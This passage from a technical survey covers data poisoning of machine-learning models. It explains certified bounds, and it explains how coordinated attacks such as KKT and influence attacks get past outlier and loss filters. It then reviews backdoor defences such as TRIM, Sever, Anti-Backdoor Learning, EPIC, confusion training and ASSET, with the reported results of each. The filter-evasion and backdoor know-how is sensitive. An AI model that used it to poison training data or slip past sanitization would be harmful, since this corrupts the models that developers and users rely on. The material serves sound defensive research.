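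Adding the centroid and slab filters to Enron raised the second ratio from 0.01 to 0.11, so the filters restricted the attacker a great deal. Yet the attack still raised the error to 28.8% with the filters, compared with 34.8% without them. The filters may have helped so little because the ratio of distance to spread hardly changed. Suya and colleagues caution that they have shown only a correlation across a few datasets.

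### How poison moves the filter

Real defenders must estimate the centroids from the poisoned mixture, so an attacker can choose the poison partly to change which points the filter accepts. Steinhardt and colleagues found that MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish remained resistant at poison rates up to 5%, but at 30% their attack raised the test error from 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish. With the fixed filter, the certified limit for MNIST-1-7 at a 30% poison rate was 7%.

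In the worked example, with r = 6, a poison rate of 30% and the true class means, the attacker could not raise the loss on clean data. Suppose instead that the defender computes the means from the mixture, and the attacker puts all the poison at x = −7.6 with label +1. For every 50 clean positive examples there are 30 poisoned ones, which pull the positive mean from 2 to −1.6. The poison is exactly 6 away from the new mean and the clean positive examples are 3.6 away, so every example passes the filter. Poison at −7.6 is far enough out to make θ = 0 the best model, which raises the loss on clean data from 0 to 1.

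If r stays the same and the attacker puts all the poison for a class at one point, that point can lie up to (1 + ε_y)r from the true mean, where ε_y is the poison rate within the class. In the example, ε_y is 60%, which raises the maximum distance from 6 to 9.6. If the overall poison rate were 3%, ε_y would be 6% and the maximum distance would be 6.36.

Poison can change the slab filter more, because moving one centroid sideways rotates the line between the two centroids. An attacker can pull a centroid until the poison is displaced mostly at right angles to the new line, a direction the slab filter does not measure. In the attack on MNIST-1-7, almost all the poison sat at one point far beyond the other class's centroid, and the centroid filter was too loose to remove it.

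*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks* measured how much an attacker gains by using the poison to shift the filter. On MNIST-1-7 with 30% poison, an attack planned around the filter as it would look on clean data raised the error by 1.1 percentage points, while a version of the same attack that recalculated the filter as the poison changed raised it by 7.5. On Enron with 3% poison, recalculating added only a few points.

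A filter that depends on the data also makes the certificate less reliable. Each poisoned example affects whether the others pass, so putting them all at one point may no longer be the best attack. The average of two attacks that pass the filter might not pass, so the argument that the attack's damage must match the upper bound no longer holds.

For a two-class SVM, Steinhardt and colleagues showed that the attacker needs at most four distinct points. They could calculate the best positions for these points for any given division of the poison among them, but they tried divisions at random and kept the most damaging result. Random trials can miss the most damaging division, so their upper bounds for this filter involve an approximation that the bounds for the fixed filter do not.

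### How far an attacker can drag a centroid

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, had already proved limits on this kind of movement for intrusion detectors that keep learning. The detector accepts traffic within a radius r of the average and updates the average with what it accepted. An attacker who wants it to accept a particular exploit sends traffic at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the exploit. This shifts the average and the edge slightly toward the exploit, and the attacker repeats the process.

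If the detector starts with n examples and never discards any, i attack examples can move the average by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii, so moving it by three radii takes about 19n examples. But such a detector adapts slowly when ordinary traffic changes. If the detector instead uses only n examples at a time, i attack examples can move the average by i/n radii, and three radii take just 3n examples. In tests with real web traffic and a detector trained on 250 requests, the attacker never had to replace more than 35% of that number before the detector accepted an exploit.

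These figures assume that the attacker supplies all the new traffic. Kloft and Laskov also considered an attacker who controls only a share ν of it, while the detector continues to accept all clean traffic. The expected movement then never exceeds

ν / (1 − ν) radii

however long the attack lasts. Since ν is a share of all the data, ν/(1 − ν) is the poison rate ε as defined here. An attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can move the average by about 0.053 radii, and moving it by a full radius would take half the traffic. The worked example follows the same rule: a poison rate of 60% in the positive class moved its mean by 0.6 × 6 = 3.6.

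The limit no longer holds if the detector moves so far that it starts to reject clean traffic, because the poison then makes up a larger share of what it learns from. Kloft and Laskov therefore suggest monitoring the false positive rate. If it exceeds a set level, the operator restores an earlier, safe version of the detector and pauses updates. They prove a similar limit under this rule. It is only slightly higher when the permitted false positive rate is small.

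### What the certificates leave out

The certificates of Steinhardt and colleagues treat the loss on clean training data as if it were the test loss. An attacker might instead push the model into overfitting, so that it does well on the clean training examples and badly on new ones. Limiting the size of the weights restricts this. A standard result, which the paper cites, is that with probability 1 − δ the two losses differ by at most

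ρR(√(4/n) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n))

where ρ is the largest size allowed for the weights and R is the largest size of an input. For the 13,007 examples in MNIST-1-7 and 99% confidence, the part in brackets is about 0.031. The product ρR has to be at least 1 for any example to have zero hinge loss, and it may be much larger. A strict guarantee would therefore add at least three percentage points to the certified error, and U* does not include this allowance.

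The assumption that the defender keeps all the clean examples is also doubtful for a strict filter. To illustrate their filters, Steinhardt and colleagues set each filter's threshold at the 70th percentile of the clean data, so each filter alone removes 30% of it. This may not matter much for telling 1s from 7s, but if the filter removes most of a rare subgroup, the trained model could make more errors than the certificate allows, even without any poison.

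The derivation also assumes that training finds the model with the lowest loss. This is realistic for an SVM, but a neural network's loss is not convex, and an attacker might be able to steer training towards a poor solution. The upper bound would then be invalid, although the algorithm might still produce useful attacks. Dogfish is a partial exception, because a neural network supplied the features but only the linear classifier was trained on poisoned data.

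Even a valid certificate gives little protection against targeted attacks. It limits the average loss on clean test data, so a certified error rate of 7% on 2,000 test images allows 140 mistakes, and a targeted attack may succeed with only one. The certificate gives no protection against backdoors, because inputs that contain the attacker's trigger do not come from the clean distribution. A model can have a low loss on clean data and still misclassify every input that contains the trigger.

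The defender needs clean data to calculate the bound. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend using it to compare filters at the design stage, on datasets known to be clean, and not as a guarantee for a deployed model.

### Certificates for training instead of filtering

Some recent work tries to certify the training process directly. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) computes limits on how much poisoning can affect a trained model. Its certificates are sound, meaning that the real effect never exceeds the limit, but they may be incomplete, so the method can fail to certify a safe model. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents a method that is both sound and complete for unmodified training.

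Other work addresses attacks that a bound on average loss does not cover. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) estimates how much an attacker would have to change the training set to alter the prediction for one chosen input. It compares the estimates before and after the nearest-neighbour relabelling that Paudice and colleagues proposed, to directly measure whether sanitization makes a targeted attack harder. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) studies certificates against backdoors.

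Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, avoid filtering by training separate classifiers on non-overlapping parts of the data and taking a majority vote, so that adding one poisoned example can change at most one vote. This guarantees individual predictions without assuming where the poison lies, and *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee extends to backdoors. But on CIFAR-10 the method could certify half of the test images against only nine added examples, compared with over 500 on MNIST.

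## Coordinated attacks that pass outlier filters

In 2018, a year after their work on certificates, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang published a set of attacks on filters in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (journal version 2022). The paper tests linear classifiers protected by centroid, slab, nearest-neighbour, subspace and loss filters. The loss filter trains a model on the whole poisoned set and removes the examples that this model fits worst.

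Each filter deleted the most suspicious 5% of each class, while the attacker added only 3% poison. A filter that ranked the examples perfectly would have removed all the poison if the attacker had split it evenly between the classes. Yet the attacks raised the test error from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on the IMDB film reviews. The same filters defeated older attacks that did not account for them.

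### Crowding some filters and obeying the others

The attacks put many poisoned examples in almost the same place. This is how five copies of an outlier passed the nearest-neighbour filter earlier, and a large enough group can make the subspace filter fail too.

The loss filter has a similar weakness. A single mislabelled outlier keeps a high loss, because one example among thousands hardly affects the model. If 3% of the data lie at one point with one label, the model can reduce its total loss a good deal by fitting that point, and every copy then has a low loss. Experiments in *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) confirmed that coordinated outliers often have a lower loss than the real data.

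Crowding is less effective against the centroid and slab filters, which are more stable. But the attacker can search for the most harmful points that stay within the filters' thresholds. Both filters allow a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two allowed points stays inside the region, which makes the search much easier. The poison still shifts the averages slightly, so the attacker recalculates them during the search.

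### Two distinct points are enough

One might expect a varied set of poisoned examples to do more damage than many copies of the same few. Koh and colleagues prove that, for two common kinds of classifier, it does not. Their theorem has three conditions:

1. The defender trains a two-class SVM or a two-class logistic regression, which is a linear classifier that outputs probabilities.
2. The feasible set is fixed, so the poison cannot move it.
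3. For each label, the allowed inputs form a convex region.

If an attacker can produce a model with some set of poisoned examples, they can also produce it with the same number of examples or fewer, placed at only two distinct points, one for each label. The number of copies at each point may be a fraction.

In SVM training, an example with zero loss has no effect on the final model, while an example with positive loss pulls the weights in the direction yx, its input multiplied by its label. Suppose 30 poisoned examples with label +1 all have positive loss under the final model. The attacker can replace them with 30 copies of their average, which lies in the feasible set because the set is convex. The average's score is the mean of the 30 original scores, so each copy also has positive loss. The combined pull of the copies equals that of the original examples, so training produces the same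 model.

In logistic regression, each example's influence on the model is weighted by the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. The attacker uses these weights to average the inputs. Because of the shape of the logistic loss, the attacker never needs more copies of this average than there were examples.

Suya and colleagues reached a similar result using a different approach. They studied one-dimensional data from two classes, each with a bell-shaped distribution, and a classifier that chooses only a threshold and which side of it to label positive. Under mild conditions, an optimal attack places all the poison at the two ends of the allowed range, with positive labels at the negative end and negative labels at the positive end.

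Real filters do not meet all the conditions. A nearest-neighbour filter may allow several separate clusters of points, and the average of two allowed points can fall between them. This matters little, because copies of the same point are each other's neighbours. Rounding word counts is a more serious departure, because the average of two emails rarely has a whole number of each word. Rounding the number of copies should make almost no difference when there are hundreds of them.

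The theorem also reduces the computation needed. At a poison rate of 3%, the attacker adds 750 reviews to IMDB's 25,000, and each review is represented by 89,527 word counts. The attacker would have to set about 67 million numbers to choose every added review separately, but only about 179,000 to choose two distinct reviews.

### Three ways to simplify the search

Even with two points, the attacker faces a hard problem:

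maximise L(θ̂; D_test) over D_p ⊆ F_β, where θ̂ minimises L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p)

L is the average loss and D_test is the test data. This is a bilevel problem, because one optimisation contains another. The attacker wants to maximise the test loss, but the poison affects that loss only through the model, which the defender trains by minimising a different objective. Each time the attacker moves a point, the defender's training has a new solution. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, which attacks regression models, notes that such problems are strongly NP-hard and generally not convex, even when the inner training problem is convex. In practice, attackers settle for approximate solutions.

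Koh and colleagues propose three attacks. One of them, the influence attack, works on the bilevel problem directly. It estimates how a small change in each poisoned point would alter the trained model and therefore the test loss. It then moves the points slightly in the most harmful direction, returns any that have left the feasible set, retrains the model and repeats. The attack is slow, and it can get stuck at a set of points that no small change would improve.

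In the KKT attack, named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for an optimum, the attacker first chooses the model that the defender should end up with, whose weights the paper calls decoy parameters. To find such weights, the attacker can train on data with many flipped labels, ignoring both the filter and the limit on the amount of poison. The attacker then has to find a small set of allowed points that leads ordinary training to the same weights.

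Training an SVM is a convex problem, so a model is the solution exactly when all the pulls on it cancel out. Suppose the defender minimises the sum of the losses divided by n, plus a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² on large weights. For a decoy θ*, the pulls cancel when

λθ* − g − ε₊x₊ + ε₋x₋ = 0

where g is the sum of yx over the clean examples with a positive loss under θ*, divided by n. The attacker places ε₊n copies at x₊ with label +1 and ε₋n copies at x₋ with label −1. Everything except x₊ and x₋ is known once the attacker has picked a decoy and a division of the poison, so the inner training problem has disappeared. What remains is to choose two points that bring the left side as close to zero as possible, while passing the filters and keeping a positive loss. This is a convex problem that standard software can solve quickly. The attacker repeats it for several decoys and divisions, and keeps the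 most damaging result.

The equation also shows why an attacker with little poison needs unusual points. At a poison rate of 3%, the average pull of the poisoned examples must be about 33 times that of the clean examples, whose individual pulls partly cancel. If the filter rejects all such points, the attacker cannot reach the decoy.

The third attack builds on the min-max method that produced the certificates. That method always adds the allowed point with the highest loss under the current model, so the loss filter limited the older version of the attack to a test error of 10%. The new version also requires each point to have a low loss under a decoy model. If the attack succeeds, the loss filter's model will resemble the decoy and will also assign the poisoned points a low loss.

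| Attack | What it simplifies | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Follows the test loss in small steps | Repeated retraining, and a risk of getting stuck |
| KKT | Fixes the final model in advance | Finding a decoy that is harmful and within reach |
| Min-max | Gives attacker and defender the same loss | Training loss may differ from test loss, and the decoy still matters |

The KKT attack raised the error on Enron to 17% in 27 seconds, while the influence attack took 286 minutes to reach the same error, over 600 times as long. An attacker who can run hundreds of attacks in a night can try many decoys or test the same poison against several possible filters.

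The KKT attack tries to reproduce the decoy model exactly with a small number of poisoned points, which may be impossible. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) improved on this method with an attack that aims only to get close to the chosen model. The new attack was about as effective as the KKT attack at raising an SVM's overall error, and much more effective against logistic regression. On MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish, it still used more poisoned points than the calculated minimum for the models it produced, so better attacks may exist.

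### When stronger regularisation helps the attacker

Regularisation, the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² on large weights in the equation above, normally stops a model from reacting too strongly to a few examples. Koh and colleagues found that a larger λ can nevertheless increase the effect of poison.

In a simple case, half of the clean examples lie at (1, 0) with label +1 and half at (−1, 0) with label −1. The model's score is ax₁ + bx₂, and it classifies the clean examples correctly whenever a is positive. The attacker adds 3% poison, half at (−50, 10) with label +1 and half at (50, −10) with label −1. The defender uses no distance filter.

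| λ | a without poison | a with poison | b with poison | Clean examples classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.37 | 1.93 | All |
| 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.20 | All |
| 4 | 0.25 | −0.01 | 0.05 | None |

With a small λ, the model can fit both the clean examples and the poison by giving a large weight to the second feature, which clean examples never use. A large λ penalizes that weight heavily. Because the poison's first coordinate is five times as large as its second, a small change in the first feature's weight, a, then fits the poison with less penalty, and a becomes negative once λ exceeds 2. Without poison, the model would classify every clean example correctly at any of these values of λ.

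The poisoned examples have zero loss in all three rows and every clean example has a positive loss, so a filter that removes the examples with the highest loss would delete clean data first.

The example is extreme, and a weakly regularised model may overfit. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023) notes that earlier research was ambivalent about whether regularisation helps. In its experiments, regularisation significantly reduced the damage from indiscriminate attacks if the defender chose its strength by checking performance on a small trusted set. This is compatible with the example, because a defender who picks λ in advance, or by testing on poisoned data, may pick a harmful value that clean validation data would expose. In the example, one trusted data point from each class would be enough to reject λ = 4.

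### Datasets, models and what the attacker knows

The attacks were much weaker on MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish than on the two text datasets. Suya and colleagues ran the influence, KKT, min-max and model-targeted attacks against an SVM, with and without the centroid and slab filters, and recorded the most effective attack's result in each case. On MNIST-1-7, the filters reduced the rise in error from 7.7 percentage points to 1.0, even at a 10% poison rate. On Dogfish, at a 3% poison rate, they cut the rise by about half, but they helped much less on Enron.

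Two further experiments on MNIST-1-7 suggest that this depends on the data. When the researchers let poisoned pixels take values up to ten times the real maximum, the increase in error at a 3% poison rate went from 2.4 to 15.6 points. When they instead replaced many easy digits with copies of digits near the boundary between the classes, the increase was 8.1 points. The text datasets have both weaknesses.

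Suya and colleagues also criticise earlier evaluations, including that of Koh and colleagues, for generating invalid poisoned points. Invalid points do not seem to explain the result on Enron. In their own tests, Suya and colleagues kept each feature within the range found in the real data, and the error remained high even with two filters. They also found that some of the attacks did less damage on Enron when given more poison. More poison would never weaken an optimal attack against an undefended model, so the reported error rates are probably below what a better attacker could achieve.

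The attacker's knowledge in these experiments includes the clean training data and even the test data, which can exaggerate the threat on a small dataset. With 3% poison on Dogfish, the best attack in the later study produced an error of 31.8% on the test images but only 6.5% on the clean training images. The attack had largely exploited peculiarities of those test images, so the error on other photographs of dogs and fish would probably have been lower. The researchers saw no such gap on Enron or MNIST-1-7.

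An attacker may have less need to know the exact training data when there is a lot of it. The KKT attack uses the clean data mainly through g, which is an average over thousands of examples. Someone with a separate collection of similar emails could use it to estimate g fairly well, and the class centroids too. An attacker who knew nothing about the type of data would be much worse off.

The theorem and the KKT attack also require training to be convex, which rules out neural networks. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, point out that decoys are hard to find for such networks because flipping labels appears to do them little harm. Even if the attacker has a decoy, training on the poisoned data is not guaranteed to lead to it. Their attack trains a second network to produce the poison, which lets it generate tens of thousands of coordinated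 examples at once.

But neural networks are not immune. Suya and colleagues cite a later attack that used 3% poison to reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95% to 81%. The defender trained normally on all the data, so we can't infer from this result whether the poison would have passed a filter.

### Defences that look for coordination

Diakonikolas and colleagues designed a filter for which coordination is a warning sign. Sever trains a model and calculates each example's gradient, which is the direction and strength of its pull on the weights. It then finds the single direction v in which the gradients vary most and gives example i the score

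τᵢ = ((∇fᵢ − ∇̄) · v)²

where ∇fᵢ is the gradient of that example and ∇̄ is the average gradient. Sever removes some of the highest-scoring examples, retrains and repeats until it finds nothing more to remove.

To change a model, poisoned examples must push its parameters strongly in a consistent direction. Many copies of one example do this, and together they can make that direction stand out. If the gradients of the clean examples do not vary too much, Sever's guaranteed error bound does not grow with the number of features, which is a major advantage for text because it has so many.

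The evaluation of Sever included the attacks of Koh and colleagues. With 1% poison on Enron, only a third of the amount used in the original experiments, the test error was 7.4% with Sever, 13.4% to 20.5% with other filters, and 3% without poison. Sever did much better than the other filters, but the attack still more than doubled the error.

*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* later tested Sever and two other defences on data about loans, heart disease, house prices and household energy use. Its attacker maximises

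αL − (1 − α)R

L measures the damage to the model and R measures how conspicuous the poison is. R is lowest for points about one standard deviation above or below the line that fits the clean data, where honest points are also common. With α = 1, which ignores stealth, some of the defences helped as long as poison made up less than about 15% of all the data. With α = 0.1, most of the defences did worse than no defence. A stealthy point does less harm than a conspicuous one, so the attacker needs more poisoned points. The paper argues that adding this many is realistic where data come from many identical sensors with the same security flaw.

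The same paper proposes BayesClean, which rejects points based on the model's predictive uncertainty at each one. It does not require the poison rate as an input, and it outperformed the earlier defences when the poison was both stealthy and plentiful.

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) states that poison placed close together easily defeats filters based on distance. Its own method, EPIC, may have a similar weakness, because it drops only examples with an unusual effect on training, and identical copies all have the same effect.

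Han and colleagues' filter relies on poisoned images resembling one another, so it should easily find many copies once the defender has confirmed one or two of them. They suggest that an attacker could respond by making the poisoned images more diverse, but leave measuring the drawbacks of doing so to future work.

For an SVM behind a centroid filter, geometry gives a rough estimate of how much spreading out the poisoned examples weakens the attack. The examples affect the SVM only through their average, as long as they all keep a positive loss. The most harmful points usually lie at the edge of the feasible set, at a distance r from the centroid, so spreading them out moves their average inwards. But with thousands of features, the attacker can shift each copy by 0.3r in a different direction that does not affect the model's score. The copies then lie about 0.42r apart, and their average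 moves inwards by less than 5%.

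## Filtering by loss and by the course of training

A loss filter scores each training example by how well a model fits it, but researchers disagree about which examples to delete. *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (Shen and Sanghavi, 2018) removes those with the highest loss, while *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) treats those with the lowest loss as suspicious. Both methods worked against backdoors in CIFAR-10 on similar networks.

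The disagreement probably comes from differences in how much poison the data contained and when in training the researchers measured the loss. In a typical backdoor attack, the attacker puts a trigger on pictures from other classes and labels them all as the target class. Until the model learns the trigger, a picture of a bird labelled "horse" has a high loss. After that, the model can predict the label from the trigger alone, and the loss is close to zero.

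Shen and Sanghavi planted 250 such pictures and filtered early in training. Li and colleagues planted 5,000 in most of their tests. For six of the nine attacks whose loss they plotted, the average loss on the poison was almost zero after two epochs, or passes through the training data. They also found that the loss fell faster when there was more poison.

Randomly mislabelled pictures, by contrast, share no trigger, so the model has to memorise them one by one, and their loss stays high for longer. Coordinated poison against a linear model can have a low loss from the start, as the attacks on loss filters showed.

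### Trimmed loss

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, designed a filter called TRIM for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number such as the price of a house. The defender has N examples, assumes that p of them are poisoned, and tries to fit the model to the other n = N − p:

1. Pick n examples at random and fit the model to them.
2. For all N examples, measure the residual, which is the gap between the recorded value and the model's prediction.
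3. Keep the n examples with the smallest residuals and fit the model again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops falling.

TRIM always stops, because neither step can raise the loss on the examples it keeps and there are a finite number of ways to choose n examples. In the experiments it took a few dozen rounds at most, but it can stop at a set of examples that doesn't have the lowest possible loss.

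Suppose the model predicts the same number for every case, so that fitting it means taking an average. The clean values are 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6, and the attacker adds three 8s. If TRIM starts with 4, 5, 5, 6 and 8, the average is 5.6. The five values closest to that are the clean ones, so TRIM ends at the clean average of 5. If it starts with 5, 6, 8, 8 and 8, the average is 7. The five closest values are the ones it already has, so it stops with all three 8s included. The average squared error is 0.4 in the first case and 1.6 in the second, so a defender who tried several random starts and kept the best fit would get the right answer.

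If TRIM does find the lowest possible loss, a short argument limits the damage. Let L* be the average loss of a model trained on the n clean examples alone. Keeping exactly those examples is one of the options, so the best option has a total loss of at most nL*. It includes at most εn poisoned examples, and therefore at least (1 − ε)n clean ones. Since no loss is negative, the average loss on these clean examples is at most

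L* / (1 − ε)

For ε = 20%, the bound is 1.25 times the loss without poison. It does not cover the clean examples that TRIM discarded, which could include most of a rare group. Jagielski and colleagues also point out that no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find the lowest loss.

Shen and Sanghavi proved that a similar procedure converges under stricter conditions. The clean values must follow a linear rule plus random noise, and the poison may change only the values to be predicted, not the inputs. The share of the data that the defender keeps must be smaller than the share that is clean. If the clean share is also high enough, and there are enough examples for the number of features, each round very probably at least halves the distance to the true rule, until the distance reaches a level that depends on the noise. More data may not reduce this remaining error, and in their simulations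 it did not when the noise was large.

Many real attacks do not meet the condition on inputs. An attacker who can choose an extreme input can pull the fitted line towards the poisoned example, which then has a small residual.

### How trimming performed

Jagielski and colleagues attacked models that predict house prices, loan interest rates and doses of the blood thinner warfarin. When poison made up 20% of the warfarin training set (ε = 25%), one type of model changed half of its predicted doses by 139% or more. With TRIM, the average squared error on all three datasets was at most 1% higher than without poison. TRIM took 0.02 seconds on the house data, while "reject on negative impact", the defence first used for spam, took almost 16 seconds and sometimes made the model worse.

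But the attack was designed to damage an undefended model, not to get past TRIM. An attacker who places the poisoned points close to the line that fits the clean data, as in the stealthy regression attacks described earlier, should be able to keep their residuals small.

TRIM also requires an estimate of how much of the data is poisoned. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tested it with assumed poison rates from 0 to 10% and found that both underestimates and overestimates increased the error.

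Shen and Sanghavi tested how much such mistakes matter for a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. With 40% of the labels systematically wrong, accuracy was 67% without trimming, 85% when they kept 55% of the data, 86% when they kept 50%, and 80% when they kept 45%. Too strict a filter did more harm when most of the labels were wrong. With 70% of the labels wrong at random, keeping only 15% of the data reduced accuracy from 81% to 68%.

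For backdoors, the method trained a new network from scratch in each round and stopped training early in most rounds. Each round left out 2% of the data, or 1,000 images, of which at least 750 must have been clean. On four poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, the method reduced attack success from 96–98% to 0.1–1.3%. It did poorly without early stopping, possibly because the network had time to learn the trigger.

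### Examples that the model learns too quickly

Selecting pictures with a low loss instead of a high one also picks out clean pictures, because many of them are easy to learn too. Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with BadNets, a backdoor whose trigger is a small pattern, and selected the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss after 20 epochs. Only 26% of these were poisoned.

Their method, Anti-Backdoor Learning, stops clean pictures from reaching such a low loss. It has four stages:

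1. Train for 20 epochs with the modified loss sign(ℓ − 0.5) · ℓ, where ℓ is the ordinary loss on an example. If ℓ falls below 0.5, the sign changes and training pushes it back up. Clean pictures stay near 0.5, while poisoned ones, according to Li and colleagues, fall too fast for this to hold them.
2. Set aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss.
3. Train normally on the whole dataset for 60 epochs to recover accuracy.
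4. For the last 20 epochs, reduce the loss on the other 99% while increasing it on the 1% set aside, so that the model unlearns the trigger.

With the modified loss, all of the pictures set aside in the BadNets test were poisoned.

The last stage, unlearning, is essential because the 1% contains only 500 pictures, which leaves at least 4,500 of the 5,000 poisoned ones in the training data. When Li and colleagues deleted the 500 and trained again, the attack still succeeded every time. Unlearning reduced its success rate to 3%. Deleting the 20% of pictures with the lowest loss also worked fairly well, reducing the rate to 11%, but at least half of those 10,000 pictures were clean. Low loss was therefore a very precise signal for a small group of poisoned examples, but much less useful for finding all of them.

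Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the method reduced average attack success from 98% to 8%. Accuracy was 85%, slightly higher than for the undefended poisoned models. When the training data contained no poison, the method lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. It was least effective against an attack that combines natural features of several pictures, which still succeeded 30% of the time.

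Later tests do not support Li and colleagues' argument that a strong backdoor has to be easy to learn. They argue that an attacker who makes the model learn the backdoor more slowly must accept a weaker attack or use more poison. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, tried to use the least poison with which each attack still worked well. An attack that gives every picture a different trigger succeeded 18% of the time against Anti-Backdoor Learning in the original tests, but 96% of the time in theirs.

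Three of the other attacks that got past Anti-Backdoor Learning succeeded at least 95% of the time. In these, some pictures carry the trigger but keep their correct label, so the trigger no longer always predicts the target class and the model takes longer to learn the connection. The attackers designed this to hide poison from filters that cluster a network's internal representations, but it also removes the fast learning that Anti-Backdoor Learning uses to detect poison.

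The method also depends on repeated passes through the data. Large language models are usually trained on most of their text only once or a few times, so a defender has much less loss history to compare.

### Examples with isolated gradients

Clean-label poison aimed at a single picture may have neither an especially high loss nor an especially low one. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* examined 500 poisoned pictures made by gradient matching and looked for the smallest group that could make the attack succeed without the others. That group was about 8% of the poison when the whole network was trained from scratch, and about 90% when only the last layer was trained. This is probably because a small change to a picture can often reproduce the update the attacker wants in a single layer, but rarely across a whole network.

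Eight per cent of 500 pictures is 40, close to the 39 poisoned pictures out of 500 that Deep k-NN removed in Han and colleagues' test. This makes it more plausible that those 39 accounted for most of that attack's effect.

Deleting the examples with the highest loss, or those the model was least confident about, removed many clean pictures and missed much of the effective poison. The effective poisoned pictures stood out by their gradients instead. Each began as a different picture, and its gradient moved towards the target's along its own path, so after a few epochs that gradient resembled neither those of its class nor those of the other effective pictures.

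EPIC, the filter based on this finding, works as follows:

1. Train normally for 10 to 30 epochs.
2. In each class, choose a set of medoids, which are real examples whose gradients best represent the rest. In total these make up 10% to 30% of the data.
3. Assign every example to the medoid with the most similar gradient.
4. Delete each medoid that has no other example assigned to it.
5. Train for a few more epochs on what is left, and repeat from step 2.

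Comparing gradients for a whole network would be slow, so EPIC uses only the gradient at the input to the last layer. This makes it almost as fast as ordinary training, and it needs no trusted data.

In 100 tests with CIFAR-10, EPIC reduced the success rate of gradient matching from 45% to 1%, but accuracy fell from 95.0% to 90.3%. When only the last layer was trained, EPIC reduced the success rate of Bullseye Polytope from 86% to 1% without lowering accuracy. It was less effective against Sleeper Agent, a clean-label backdoor whose success rate fell from 79% to 12%.

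The paper proves that EPIC hardly changes the course of the training loss if the deleted examples contribute little to the total gradient. This guarantee does not extend to test accuracy, which fell by almost five points. The deleted pictures may matter little for fitting the training set but still help the model with unusual new pictures.

To get past EPIC, an attacker would need effective poison whose gradients form clusters. The paper argues that keeping the gradients of many images similar throughout training would take too much computation and might weaken the attack, but it does not test this. It leaves open whether an attacker could produce clusters by choosing the original images more carefully.

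### Confusion training

Trimmed loss and EPIC rely on mostly ordinary training to reveal the poison, while Anti-Backdoor Learning changes the loss function to widen the gap in loss between poisoned and clean examples. Qi and colleagues depart further from ordinary training, pointing out that a defender does not need to train a useful model at this stage. Because the attacker has already handed over the data and cannot interfere again, the defender can train a deliberately bad model solely to separate poison from clean data.

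Their method, confusion training, uses a small trusted set:

1. Train a model normally on the suspect data, so that it learns both the real classes and the trigger.
2. Continue training on two batches at a time. One comes from the suspect data with its given labels. The other comes from the trusted set, with wrong labels chosen at random each time.
3. Give the trusted batch more weight, by minimising (1/λ)ℓ_suspect + ((λ − 1)/λ)ℓ_trusted, with λ greater than 2.
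4. Flag every suspect example whose label the model still predicts correctly.

The random labels break the connection between, say, the shape of a horse and the label "horse". Trusted pictures do not contain the trigger, so the connection between the trigger and its label survives. Drawing new wrong labels each time prevents the model from memorising them. A picture never receives its correct label, which makes the model worse than chance on clean pictures and keeps the false positive rate down.

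Qi and colleagues repeat the process several times. After each round they set aside the examples with the highest loss, which are mostly clean, so the share of poison in the remaining data rises and the trigger becomes easier to learn. They also search only the classes that look like possible targets.

With 2,000 trusted images, confusion training caught at least 96% of the poison from each of 11 backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, including all the attacks that had evaded Anti-Backdoor Learning. The false positive rate was at most 3.5%, and after filtering, no attack succeeded more than 4% of the time. When the data contained no poison, the filter removed 2.2% of it.

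The main effect of a smaller trusted set is that more clean data is flagged as poisoned. With 250 trusted pictures, the false positive rate rose to as much as 21%, and recall fell to 84% for one attack. Attack success was still at most about 5%, and accuracy stayed above 91%. Two of the four networks that Qi and colleagues tried often failed, apparently because they were harder to train.

### ASSET

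Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *ASSET* that confusion training completely misses some attacks. One is Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor that needs only 25 poisoned pictures among CIFAR-10's 50,000. Its trigger is a faint pattern computed to contain strong features of the target class. The random labels used in confusion training weaken the connection between those features and the class, so they also weaken the trigger. Confusion training and Anti-Backdoor Learning caught none of the 25 pictures, and the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time.

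Confusion training also failed when half of the training set was poisoned. It detected none of the poisoned examples, perhaps because Qi and colleagues had tuned its settings on smaller amounts of poison.

ASSET trains a model with two opposing updates. In the simple version, each round has two steps:

1. Take a batch of trusted pictures and adjust the model to give all classes nearly equal scores. The loss here is the variance of the scores, so no labels are needed.
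2. Take a batch of suspect pictures and adjust the model in the opposite direction, to increase the loss.

Clean pictures in the suspect data look like the trusted ones, so the two updates roughly cancel out for them. Only the second update affects the poison, which ends up with a high loss. The defender decides what the model learns to do, which is why poison gets a low loss in confusion training and a high one in ASSET.

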